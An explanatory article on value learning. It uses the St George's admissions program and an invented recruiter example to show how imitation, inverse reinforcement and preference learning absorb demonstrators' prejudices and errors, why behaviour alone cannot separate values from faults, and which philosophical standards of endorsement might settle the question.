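# Which parts of a flawed demonstrator a value learner should refuse to copy

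## What a demonstration contains and how a learner copies it

Value learning is a field of artificial intelligence research in which a system, called a value learner, infers from people what it should aim at, because nobody has managed to write the aim down in full. The demonstrator is the person or group whose conduct or ratings the system learns from, such as a surgeon, a driver, a panel of paid raters or a firm's recruiters. Demonstrators make mistakes, take shortcuts and hold prejudices, and the record of their conduct or ratings includes these faults along with their skill and standards. A learner that copies the whole record copies the faults too. The problem is to decide which parts it should refuse to copy and how to tell them from the rest.

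### The St George's admissions program

A well-documented early case began in the 1970s, before most machine learning, when Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School in London and an admissions assessor, started writing a program to sift written applications. About three-quarters of applicants were rejected at this stage, while about 70 percent of those interviewed received an offer, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. Franglen wanted to save time and remove inconsistencies between assessors. He studied how he and his colleagues chose, then wrote rules to reproduce their choices. By 1979, after repeated adjustment, the program's results had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings, according to the British Medical Journal editorial *A Blot on the Profession* (1988). (IEEE Spectrum gives the same figure as a rate of agreement, which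 is a different measure.) By 1982 the program did all of the initial selection.

The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. These were proxies, meaning allowed inputs that carry information about a forbidden one. A non-European name could add 15 points to an applicant's score, and being a woman added three on average, with higher scores being worse. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, saw the effect in November 1986. He recounts in *A Racist Episode – A Necessary Reminder* (Collier, 2020) that he asked an administrator to enter one applicant first as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The score rose from 19 to 37, an increase equal to the two penalties combined. The first version would get an interview and the second a rejection.

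Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality. The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. Its report came out on 25 February 1988, and the school accepted that the allegations were proven, according to a minister's written answer in Hansard's *St. George's medical school* (1988). Each year, as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or origin.

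The program did what its author built it to do and was, in the editorial's words, "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system". Matching the panel more closely would not have helped, because success was measured against the panel's own gradings and a perfect copy would have reproduced all of the panel's prejudice. When an internal review noticed the rules about names and birthplaces, Franglen answered that they came from data on earlier admissions and would make only a marginal difference. He was right about where the rules came from, but this was a problem because the earlier admissions were themselves biased. The program did have the accidental benefit of turning a habit into numbers that an outsider could read. St George's admitted a larger share of students with non-European names than most London medical schools (12%, against 5% at the Westminster), and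 IEEE Spectrum's view is that the school got caught only because it had put its bias into code.

### Three ways of learning from people

Franglen did by hand what imitation learning does automatically. The data pair each situation with what the demonstrator did in it, and training adjusts the system to make the recorded actions as probable as it can. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe this as learning how an expert does a task. They warn that an expert who falls short of the ideal can put bias and errors into the data, which the system may then replicate. Sagheb and Losey (2025), in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, write the recorded action as *a* = *a\** + *ε*, where *a\** is the ideal action the person meant to show and *ε* is an error. The designer wants the system to match *a\**, but the data contain only *a*.

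Inverse reinforcement learning tries to learn why the demonstrator acts as they do. From the demonstrator's behaviour, the system infers a reward function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how good the demonstrator considers it, and then looks for behaviour that scores well under that rule. This is useful because a goal can still guide the system in situations the demonstrator never faced, where a list of past actions cannot. However, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) notes that several reward functions can produce the same best behaviour, and there is a proof that behaviour alone does not determine values.

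Preference learning also learns a reward function, but from comparisons. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people viewed pairs of short segments of a system's behaviour and chose the one they preferred. The system fitted a reward function to those choices and trained to maximise it. Developers of language models now do the same with pairs of written responses, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters judge under instructions and time pressure, and may prefer a confident answer even when it is wrong, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out.

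To get from choices to rewards, both of the latter methods need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is noisily rational choice: people take better options more often, with random slips. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, show that a single formula covers demonstrations and comparisons alike:

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{\beta r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{\beta r(c')}}$$

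Here *c* is the option the person took, *r*(*c*) is its reward, and the sum runs over every option open to them. A comparison has two options, while a demonstration has as many as the person could have shown, and the learner has to guess what those were. The number *β* measures how reliable the person is. They choose at random when *β* = 0 and almost always take the best option when *β* is large. With only two options, the probability of taking the first is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where *x* is *β* times the first option's reward minus the second's.

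The formula allows only random errors, which are more frequent when two options are nearly equal in value and less frequent when they are far apart. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the standard counterexample of a man who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict his behaviour very well and still get his values wrong. Because his lapses all go the same way, a learner that expects only random errors will conclude that he likes to smoke.

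### A recruiter in numbers

Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm wants to train a résumé screener on its recruiters' past choices. Each applicant has a quality score, rejection counts as zero, and *β* is 1. A recruiter then shortlists an applicant of quality 1 with probability 0.73, the logistic function of 1. A foreign-sounding name subtracts 0.8 from the score, which lowers the probability to 0.55. A late hour subtracts 0.5, because a tired recruiter finds it quicker to reject than to write up a reason for shortlisting. The late hour alone lowers the probability to 0.62. If both apply, the score is −0.3 and the probability is 0.43.

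| Applicant of quality 1 | Score after deductions | Probability of shortlisting |
|---|---|---|
| No deduction | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Late hour | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Foreign-sounding name | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| Both | −0.3 | 0.43 |

A screener trained by imitation learns these frequencies. If it made decisions at random in the learned proportions, which few firms would want, it would pass about 550 of 1,000 daytime applicants of quality 1 with foreign-sounding names, and about 730 of 1,000 with familiar names. If a firm instead passes everyone whose predicted probability is above 0.6, the screener no longer rejects 27 in 100 strong applicants with familiar names for no reason, but the prejudice gets worse. It passes every daytime applicant of quality 1 with a familiar name and rejects every one with a foreign-sounding name, so the recruiters' partial bias becomes total exclusion at that level of quality.

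Inverse reinforcement learning treats the random slips as noise but the 0.8 penalty as something the firm wants. Under the inferred reward function, an applicant with a foreign-sounding name needs a quality of 1.8 to rank level with other applicants whose quality is 1.0. The method is attractive because the reward function generalizes, but that also means the firm could apply the same penalty to a new kind of post, for which its recruiters had never rejected anybody.

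In preference learning, the recruiter compares two résumés of equal quality and picks the one with the familiar name 69 times in 100 (the logistic function of 0.8). The reward model also learns this bias. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the fixed *β*. Fixing *β* amounts to assuming that people depart from their real preferences at random and equally often in every situation, so a systematic departure becomes part of the learned reward, and a system trained on that reward can reproduce or amplify the bias.

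The late hour affects the learner differently from the name. If the record has no time of day and files reach the recruiters in random order, the deduction is equally likely to fall on any candidate and looks like a little extra noise. If one employment agency always sends its candidates in the evening, the deduction falls on that agency's candidates, and all three methods will learn to mark them down. Real records often lack the data needed to tell these cases apart. Kleinberg et al. (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, cite evidence that radiologists' errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start. They know of no algorithm automating medical judgements that takes fatigue into account, and say that developers typically do not collect the hours worked. They include résumé screening and college admissions among the tasks with the same defect, in which the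 developer hopes to capture expertise but trains on whatever the expert happened to decide that day.

### Six things in one record

A recruiter's choices contain more than a name penalty and the effects of a tired evening. Sorting the contents by where they come from helps.

| Content | What it is | Hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed norm | A standard the recruiter would stand by on reflection | She prefers applicants who have already done the work the post requires |
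| Random slip | An error with no direction | She clicks "reject" on the wrong row |
| False belief | A mistake about the facts | She marks down a foreign degree because she wrongly thinks it unaccredited |
| Prejudice | Worse treatment of a group for no reason the task supplies | She marks down a foreign-sounding name on an otherwise identical résumé |
| Convenience | A pattern that saves effort or serves her incentives but not the task | She rejects more files late in the day because a rejection needs no write-up |
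| Arbitrary custom | A practice that could as well have been otherwise | She turns away résumés over two pages because the firm always has |

Only the random slips shrink as the firm collects more data. The others are regular patterns, which are what a learner looks for. The first row holds endorsed values, which the person would stand by under some stated standard of reflection. A regular pattern that fails such a standard is an unendorsed habit. The last row could be either an endorsed value or an unendorsed habit. If asked about the two-page rule, the recruiter might drop it at once, or might say that any fixed limit is better than none and keep it.

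The rows also overlap, as they do at St George's. The program there deducted points from applicants with non-European names, and the deduction could have had several sources. One is the belief that a foreign name signals weak English, which the British Medical Journal's editorial called an inefficient test. The belief was also false here, since everyone who applied on the standard university form would have had a good command of the language. Another possible source is convenience, because a school with about 12 applicants for each place needs a quick way to reduce the number. Often, the editorial added, discrimination has no explanation beyond "historical and cultural traditions". The deduction is the same whichever source is right, but the remedy differs. Proof of good English should sway a selector who falsely believes that foreign applicants speak it poorly, but it won't sway one who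 dislikes foreigners. Tests on hiring and lending records can show that a penalty exists, but finding its cause is harder.

### What refusing can mean

The bluntest way to refuse is to leave out the suspect material or give it less weight. Horter and colleagues weight each comparison separately. A language model estimates how likely it is that a cognitive bias shaped the rater's choice, and the higher the estimate, the closer *β* goes to zero, so that the comparison has almost no effect on the reward model. Even when the biased answer won three times as often as the correct one in the training data, their models chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained the ordinary way. The biases were errors of reasoning, such as anchoring on a first impression or the sunk-cost fallacy. The researchers removed the stereotyping examples from one of their two datasets because they considered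 these social rather than cognitive biases, so the result does not directly bear on the 0.8.

A second option is to correct the record and train on what the demonstrator should have done. Sagheb and Losey assume that a person meant some action close to the one they showed, and their learner picks the simplest policy that would explain all the demonstrations. With 20 human demonstrators, in tasks that included air hockey with a robot arm, this produced better policies than copying the mistakes or ignoring them. The method is meant for continuous movements, and it relies on demonstrators whose actions scatter around a shared intention. If recruiters all mark down the same names, their errors don't scatter in that way, and the simplest policy that explains their decisions would keep the penalty.

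The learner can also ask for more demonstrations. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot starts with demonstrations in which people may have attended to some features of the task and neglected others. It identifies the features that the demonstrations leave underspecified, directs the person's attention to them and requests new demonstrations, which it treats as differing in reliability from the first batch. A screener could similarly show a recruiter pairs of files that differ only in the name, though a recruiter who knows she is being watched may judge these pairs more fairly than she judges files in her ordinary work.

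Finally, a system can learn the fault without acting on it. Evans and colleagues built a model that infers a person's biases and false beliefs together with their preferences. In one example, an agent walks through a small grid of restaurants and eats at the donut shop two times out of three. A model that does not account for temptation infers that the agent prefers donuts and treats the third visit, to a vegetarian café, as noise. Their model allows for people who overvalue whatever is close at hand, and it gave a probability of 0.59, slightly above even odds, that the agent preferred the café. A screener of this type would treat the 0.8 as a fact about the firm's recruiters. It could use the 0.8 to predict which good applicants they had wrongly turned away, but would leave it out when scoring new ones. Evans and colleagues could separate temptation from taste because they had written the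 form of the temptation into the model beforehand, whereas nothing in the recruiters' record marks the 0.8 as a fault.

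## Why conduct alone does not separate values from faults

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that however much of a person's conduct a learner sees, it cannot tell from the conduct alone which part comes from what she wants and which from how she goes about getting it. A firm therefore cannot separate the two by keeping more files on her conduct, or better ones.

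### One record, three recruiters

Armstrong and Mindermann split a person in two. One half is her reward function, *R*. The other is what they call a planner, *p*, which covers everything between wanting and doing: skill, false beliefs, haste, bias. Feed the reward function into the planner and out comes a policy, *π*, which is what she does in each situation:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only the demonstrator's policy, *π*, and has to choose among all the pairs of planner and reward function that yield it. This is like being told that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to name the first.

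At least three quite different people would each produce the invented recruiter's daytime figures of 0.73 for a familiar name and 0.55 for a foreign-sounding one. In the table, *q* is the applicant's quality, and rejecting an applicant is worth zero to all three.

| Reading | What shortlisting is worth to her | How she chooses | Quality 1, foreign-sounding name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair aim, biased planner | *q* | Subtracts 0.8 for a foreign-sounding name, then chooses noisily rationally | 0.55 |
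| Prejudiced aim, rational planner | *q*, minus 0.8 for a foreign-sounding name | Chooses noisily rationally | 0.55 |
| Both signs reversed | −*q* | Flips the sign of what she wants, subtracts 0.8 for a foreign-sounding name, then chooses as above | 0.55 |

The third recruiter wants the worst applicants but acts against this aim so often that she mostly picks the good ones. This description fits every file as well as the other two do, even though it sounds absurd.

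The choice of reading matters once the firm builds a screener to pursue the inferred reward. Suppose one applicant has a foreign-sounding name and quality 1.5, and another has a familiar name and quality 1. The fair reward function ranks the first applicant higher, while the prejudiced and reversed ones rank the second higher. The reversed one would rank an applicant of no quality above both.

There are more than three possibilities. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. To prove it, they use a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns that policy. The recruiter's choices are therefore also consistent with wanting to hire only people born on a Tuesday and being very bad at it.

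### Why more data and simpler explanations do not help

The theorem gives the learner all the data at the outset. It assumes that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so there is nothing left to observe. With a finite record the reason is just as plain. Call the fair reading *A*, the prejudiced reading *B* and the record *D*. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(A \mid D)}{P(B \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid A)}{P(D \mid B)} \times \frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

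Both readings give every decision in the record the same probability, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds between the readings stay the same, even after a million files.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Doubling every reward changes no choice, which is harmless because the ranking of outcomes stays the same. Other ambiguities disappear if the learner can watch a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. The ambiguity from unknown irrationality remains, and it can be harmful. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result about regret, the gap between what a course of action achieves and the best that was possible. Whatever the learner does, some reward function compatible with the conduct makes its regret at least half the worst possible regret.

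The paper's main result is that choosing the simpler explanation, as statisticians usually do to break a tie, fails here too. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Given any planner and reward function that fit the recruiter, a few more lines of code can run the planner on the reward function and produce her policy. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.

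Three compatible pairs can be built by adding only a few lines to the recruiter's policy, which makes them about as simple as a compatible pair can be. In the first, she wants nothing, and her planner is just her policy. In the second, she wants to press exactly the button she does press for each file, and she always does what best satisfies her wants at that moment. In the third, she wants to press any other button, and she always does what least satisfies her wants. All three are useless, because the first gives a screener no aim, the second has it copy the recruiter, faults included, and the third has it do anything except what she did.

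Reversing the signs of a sensible pair also makes it only two minus signs longer. The recruiter's fair and prejudiced readings are about equally long, because each contains the number 0.8 and a rule for spotting foreign-sounding names. They differ only in which half of the pair contains them.

The argument has two weaknesses. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and somebody could design a language in which the correct pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable, though there is no agreed definition of a reasonable one. They also only conjecture that the sensible pair is longer than the useless ones. A full account of a person's biases would have to explain, for example, why an irrelevant number shifts her estimate of a price more for chocolate than for wine, and by how much. The case against simplicity does not need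 the conjecture, though, because a reward function and its exact opposite tie, so the learner cannot choose between them. Changing the measure of complexity does not solve the problem either. Counting running time as well as length leaves the useless pairs near the minimum. Requiring the planner and reward function to be about equally complex removes those three pairs but admits mixtures of them.

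Breaking the tie requires an assumption from outside the record. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, meaning a belief about which reward functions people are likely to have, or about what counts as roughly rational, that no amount of observation could supply. They see this as a case of David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is". For the recruiter, one such assumption would be that the firm wants people who do the job well and that a name doesn't affect how well someone does it. Someone has to assert this assumption to decide between the fair and the prejudiced readings, because the million files can't settle the question.

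Looking inside the decision maker might help. In one of the paper's examples, Alice holds a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She would make the same call whether she wanted the money and judged by the cards, or wanted to flatter Bob by letting him win and judged from his confident manner that he held the one hand that beats hers. If Alice were a computer program, someone reading her code could see whether she had used the cards or Bob's manner, provided that the variables mean what their names suggest. A human brain has no named variables, and evidence beyond conduct, such as Alice's own account, needs an assumption about how it relates to her values.

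### Writing the faults down

Evans and colleagues, whose agent ate donuts two times out of three, make their normative assumption by listing the faults the agent may have. It may be wrong about the facts, or may discount the future in a way that leads it to abandon its own plans. They multiply a reward *d* steps away by 1/(1 + *kd*), where *k* sets how impatient the agent is. People who discount like this would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30, but would take the $100 when the thirtieth day came. "Naive" agents do not foresee such reversals, while "sophisticated" agents do and may take a longer route to avoid the donut shop. The model assigns a probability to each combination of tastes, beliefs, agent type, impatience and random noise according to how well it explains the agent's route.

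Some behavior remains ambiguous. A walker who takes the long way to the vegetarian café may be avoiding the donut shop, or may have set out for a noodle shop that she wrongly thought was open. The model assigns a probability to each explanation.

Evans and colleagues tested whether the model's inferences were sensible by asking people to judge the same walks. In the first test, 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and saw two earlier trips that suggested a liking for the vegetarian café. They gave their highest ratings to explanations involving temptation, which the walker gave in to on one route and avoided on the other. In the second test, 31 people explained one walk and 40 the other in their own words, without information about the walker's knowledge or tastes. The model and the judges agreed on the three most likely explanations for each walk, and false beliefs and plain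 preference ranked above temptation.

The third test used the three trips with two donut stops. Of 50 judges, 54% concluded that the walker preferred the café, and Evans and colleagues compared this with the model's probability of 0.59. The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the margin of error was seven percentage points, which is consistent with an even split, and because a share of judges is a different quantity from a model's probability. More importantly, all three tests compare the model with other people's guesses rather than with what a real walker wanted. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard among their priorities for further work.

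### Learning the faults from data

A list of faults covers only those that somebody thought of. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from demonstrations instead. The theorem rules out doing this without assumptions, so they looked for weak ones. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks. They also assumed either that the learner knows the demonstrator's reward function in some of the tasks or that the demonstrator is close to optimal.

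Their demonstrators were simulated agents that moved around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents were optimal, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. Each type came in versions with and without random slips. A neural network represented the planner. In the first method, the network learned how an agent plans from 7,000 demonstrations with known rewards, and the researchers then used it to infer the rewards behind 1,000 more. In the second method, all 8,000 demonstrations had unknown rewards. The network first learned to plan like an optimal agent, and training then adjusted the planner and rewards together until they fitted the demonstrations.

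The score is the share of the greatest possible reward that a system collects when it plans with the inferred reward function.

| Method | Average score over all demonstrators |
|---|---|
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned planner, starting from an optimal one | 86.4% |
| Planner assumed to be noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Planner assumed to be optimal | 67.0% |
| Learned planner, no optimal start | 2.6% |

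The last row illustrates the theorem. Without the push towards optimality, nothing steered the system away from the useless pairs, and the rewards it inferred were almost worthless. Yet it predicted 72.4% of the optimal agent's moves on new grids, while the version with the optimal start predicted 63.6%. A developer who chose between them by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one with the worse rewards.

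Shah and colleagues called their findings mixed because the network planned poorly. For an optimal demonstrator, replacing the network with an exact calculation gave a score of 98.1%, while the two learning methods scored about 87%. The exact calculation assumed that every demonstrator was optimal, yet it scored above 96% for several biased demonstrators that made no random slips. For a demonstrator whose only fault was random slips, it scored only 8.7%. Better networks could reduce the loss from poor planning, as the researchers expected, but they would need the same assumptions.

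Assuming that the recruiter is close to optimal rules out the reversed reading. But a recruiter who wants to avoid foreign-sounding names and does avoid them is closer to optimal than one who wants good workers and keeps marking some of them down. If the prejudice is a fault, the assumption therefore favours the wrong one of the two remaining readings. Known rewards would serve the firm better. If the firm could specify which decisions it wanted for several thousand files, a learner could identify the 0.8 as a feature of how recruiters choose and remove it elsewhere.

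### What a known fault reveals

A fault that the learner understands can even be useful. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated eight kinds of departure from rational planning, each at several strengths, and measured how much an observer could learn about the reward function from each. In one simulation, a driver has to merge into traffic. A far-sighted driver merges between two other cars whether she cares a lot about speed or only a little. A short-sighted driver who cares a lot about speed goes off the road to overtake the car in front, while one who cares less merges. An observer who knew how far ahead the driver planned could narrow four possible reward functions to about two by watching the most short-sighted driver, but learned almost nothing about which of the four applied by watching the far-sighted one.

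In small, randomly generated tasks, seven of the eight faults made conduct more revealing than rational conduct at one or more strengths. The exception was a distorted sense of gains and losses. Random slips were among the seven, and the recruiter example shows why. If she never slipped, she would shortlist everybody with a score above zero. Every daytime applicant of quality 1 would get through, whatever the name, and the penalty would show only among applicants of quality between 0 and 0.8. But she slips more often when a score is close to zero, so the gap between the shortlisting rates of 0.73 and 0.55 reveals how large the penalty is.

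The advantage depends on knowing the fault. When the simulated learner assumed that a biased person was noisily rational, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored her conduct and kept its initial guess. In many cases it did much better when it assumed the right kind of fault, even if it got the strength wrong. For instance, if the name penalty is 0.8 and a firm allows for 0.5, the inferred reward function would contain a penalty of 0.3 instead of the full 0.8.

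Chan and colleagues used simulated people partly because no one can measure the accuracy of such an inference for real people. Researchers would need to know each person's true reward function, which they could infer only by making assumptions about that person's irrationality, and that irrationality is what they are studying.

### How far a wrong assumption misleads

Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* gives another case, like the smoker's, in which a model can predict well and still get values wrong. A model infers shoppers' tastes from the drinks they buy but has no data on the weather. People want cold drinks on warm days. The model may attribute this preference to something else that coincides with warm weather, or conclude that shoppers hardly care which drink they get. More sales data of the same kind will not correct the error. Steinhardt suggests judging an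 inferred taste by whether it supports good predictions in many different settings, which would expose a model that fits by coincidence. This test would not help with the recruiter, because all three readings of the recruiter's conduct lead to the same predictions about every file in every setting.

Researchers differ on how much damage a slightly wrong assumption does. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, have a pessimistic result and an optimistic one. The pessimistic result is that, where actions vary continuously, one can always construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner's model expects and whose true reward function is nevertheless far from the inferred one. Such a person is contrived, because her oddities have to fall on precisely the actions that happened to enter the data. The optimistic result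 excludes people like her by a smoothness condition, and then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^{*} \rVert^{2}\right] \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

Here *θ\** stands for the numbers that define the true reward function and *θ̃* for the inferred ones. *D* is the average divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts she would do given her true reward function, and *c* measures how strongly the condition holds. The expected squared error in the reward is then at most proportional to the error in the model, so a better model of people gives a tighter guarantee. The condition means roughly that making chocolate more rewarding never makes someone who already prefers it more likely to choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation task can violate this condition.

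The researchers also tried the idea on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft to a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. A learner built to treat them as near-perfect pilots got the pad's position wrong. Its estimate improved steadily as the researchers shifted its model of the pilot from near-perfect towards the real players.

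Two reward functions can be numerically almost identical and still rank all policies in opposite orders, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring a learner's error by numerical distance. They instead use a distance from 0 to 1 that is zero only when two reward functions rank all policies alike. If the learner is even slightly wrong about how steeply the person discounts the future, or about what her actions lead to, nothing guarantees that the distance between the inferred reward function and hers is below 0.5, a distance at which two reward functions are nearly unrelated.

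The reason is easiest to see with discounting. Suppose the person's reward function adds a bonus whenever she enters a state of the world and subtracts it when she leaves. At the right discount rate, these changes cancel along every path, so they do not affect her conduct. At a slightly different rate, they leave a remainder. Because the bonus can be arbitrarily large, the remainder can outweigh the rest of the reward function.

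A wrong *β*, by contrast, does no harm. If the learner thinks the recruiter's *β* is 2 when it is 1, it halves the weight on quality and halves the name penalty to 0.4, and ranks all applicants as before. (This applies to a single *β* for the whole record. Reliability that varies from one comparison to the next, which Horter and colleagues tried to correct, is another matter.)

The two papers are compatible because Skalse and Abate describe the worst reward function that could be behind the conduct, while Hong and colleagues describe an average over data from people who meet their condition. Skalse and Abate add that a designer who can exclude the troublesome reward functions beforehand may avoid their result. The optimistic bound is of little use to the firm until it has determined what its recruiters want, because *D* compares the model with the recruiter given her true reward function.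 A firm that assumes noisy rationality will find that the model predicts its recruiters perfectly, but it can work out *D* only if it already knows whether the 0.8 belongs in the reward function.

### Demonstrators who change

The results so far assume that a person's way of choosing is fixed, but a recruiter in her first year is still learning who does well in the job. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) finds that what an observer can infer from someone like her depends on how she learns.

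Suppose first only that the demonstrator is a no-regret learner, meaning that her average shortfall against the best available policy shrinks towards zero. An observer can then do almost as well as she does by copying her previous choice. In a task with a single repeated choice, the observer's total shortfall exceeds hers by at most 1, where 1 is the most that a single choice can be worth. But the observer cannot learn the rest of her reward function. If she always takes the first option, it may be worth 1 and the others nothing, or all the options may be equally good. Her behaviour fits both cases, so any method of inference will be badly wrong in one of them, however long it observes her. Similarly, a recruiter who settles on engineers for a post leaves no evidence of whether she thinks physicists are nearly as good or hopeless, which the firm will want to know when it runs out of engineers.

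The observer can learn more if the demonstrator's estimates converge on the true reward function and she keeps making noisily rational choices based on them. The observer can then count how often she takes each option and recover the whole reward function, apart from a constant, with a guaranteed limit on the error. The guarantee holds only once she has tried every option, and it weakens as her rarest choice becomes rarer. Some further guarantees for this kind of learner are still conjectures, and the paper reports no experiments. Both cases also assume that she improves, but some demonstrators may not. Recruiters, for example, never see how the people they rejected would have worked out, so they may never see the evidence against a false belief about foreign degrees.

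A person's choices can also shift while her values stay the same. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that someone who compares two clips of a self-driving car may be judging what the car will do next as well as what it did. A short road along a cliff is the better route only if the car drives well, so a rater who overestimates the car's skill may teach it to take that road.

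Researchers used simulated driving to test whether a video people had just watched would affect the preferences they reported. One group watched the car overtake safely, a second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw neither video. Participants then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, each pairing a faster clip with a more cautious one. The researchers recruited 259 people and, after attention checks, analysed 46 in each group. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). The effect was small, the group that saw neither video did not differ significantly from either of the others, and the analysis included only answers given with extremely high confidence. This evidence is modest, but it concerns the kind of comparison that developers use to train language models. A learner that expects only random slips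 would infer that the people who saw the crash value caution more, even though the researchers had assigned the videos at random.

### How people read each other

People judge one another's values every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation. The two researchers leave finding a minimal set of these assumptions to later work, but the experiments above suggest what some of them are.

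People assume that others act sensibly by their own lights, even if they don't make the best choice. Shah and colleagues build this assumption into their second method, and it rules out the interpretation that the recruiter wants the worst applicants. People also expect a person to approach similar tasks in similar ways, so an observer cannot explain each of the recruiter's files by a different fault. They also draw on a common set of faults when they explain behavior. The judges who explained the restaurant walks in their own words mostly wrote about temptation, not knowing what was open, or simple liking, and few of their explanations fell outside the model's categories. Finally, people have firm ideas about what others are likely to want, for example that a recruiter presumably wants somebody who can do the job.

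Only the last of these separates the fair recruiter from the prejudiced one, and it is also the one people are least likely to agree on. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, in which people disagreed about which choice in a well-known puzzle was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Most observers would put a tired recruiter's late rejections down to fatigue, but they would disagree about a recruiter who favours graduates of her own university. An observer who shares the prejudiced recruiter's distrust of foreign-sounding names will see good judgement where another sees prejudice, even though both can predict her next thousand decisions equally well.

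## Choosing a standard for what a person endorses

The firm cannot tell from the recruiter's record whether the name penalty is a fault, so it needs a standard for what she endorses. The simplest standard is whatever she approves of today, but under it she could never be mistaken. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) makes this objection to the view that a thing is wrong for you whenever you disapprove of it. On that view, even an arbitrary attitude is infallible, and nobody has a reason to reflect. Most rival standards therefore use idealization, which replaces what a person wants now with what she would want if she were better informed and more reflective. These standards differ in what they improve about her, and some of the recruiter's habits pass one standard and fail another.

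### Wanting to be moved by a desire

Harry Frankfurt's essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire move you to act. Frankfurt describes three drug addicts, all of whom take the drug. The unwilling addict craves it but wants his desire to abstain to win. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to renew it if it faded. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has cravings but no view about which of his desires should move him.

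Frankfurt was writing about free will, but his test also applies to recruiters. An unwilling recruiter notices that foreign-sounding names put her off and wishes they did not, so she does not endorse the penalty she gives them. A willing recruiter regards her distrust as sound instinct and endorses it. A wanton recruiter has never thought about the matter, so she has no view of the penalty for the firm to discover. A recruiter who does not know that she marks these names down may well be wanton in this sense.

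The test uses her actual beliefs and second-order volitions, without idealizing them. It excludes her late rejections if she would rather not be moved by the wish to skip a write-up. It keeps her habit of marking down a foreign degree, even though she is mistaken about accreditation, because the habit comes from a desire to hire qualified people, and she is glad to be moved by that desire. Frankfurt also sets no standard for how people form second-order volitions, and grants that they may form them capriciously.

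In *Free Agency* (1975), in the same volume, Gary Watson asks why a desire about a desire should have any special authority, since it is just one more desire in the conflict. Frankfurt had tried to answer this objection in advance. He wrote that a person need not go on to form third- and fourth-order desires, because a decisive commitment to one desire "resounds" through all the orders. Watson found this reply arbitrary. He argued that if the commitment gives a desire its authority, ranking desires into orders is unnecessary.

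Watson separated valuing from desiring. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without seeing any reason to do it. A person's values are the principles and ends that she would say, in "a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", define a good and defensible life. Upbringing can produce desires that only sound like values. Someone taught that divorce is wicked may still recoil from it after she has stopped seeing any reason to stay married. A recruiter who learned at home to distrust foreigners may say that certain applicants "won't fit in". On Watson's account, saying this does not make her distrust a value, though it would be one if she defended it calmly and sincerely.

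### Calm judgements made consistent

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls sought principles to govern a society, but his method also suits one person's standards. He first sets aside judgements that people make hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. He calls the rest "considered judgements". The person then looks for principles that fit them, and adjusts principles and judgements in turn until they agree, which Rawls calls "reflective equilibrium". The method improves the conditions under which the person judges and makes their judgements and principles more consistent, and it starts from whatever they are calmly confident about.

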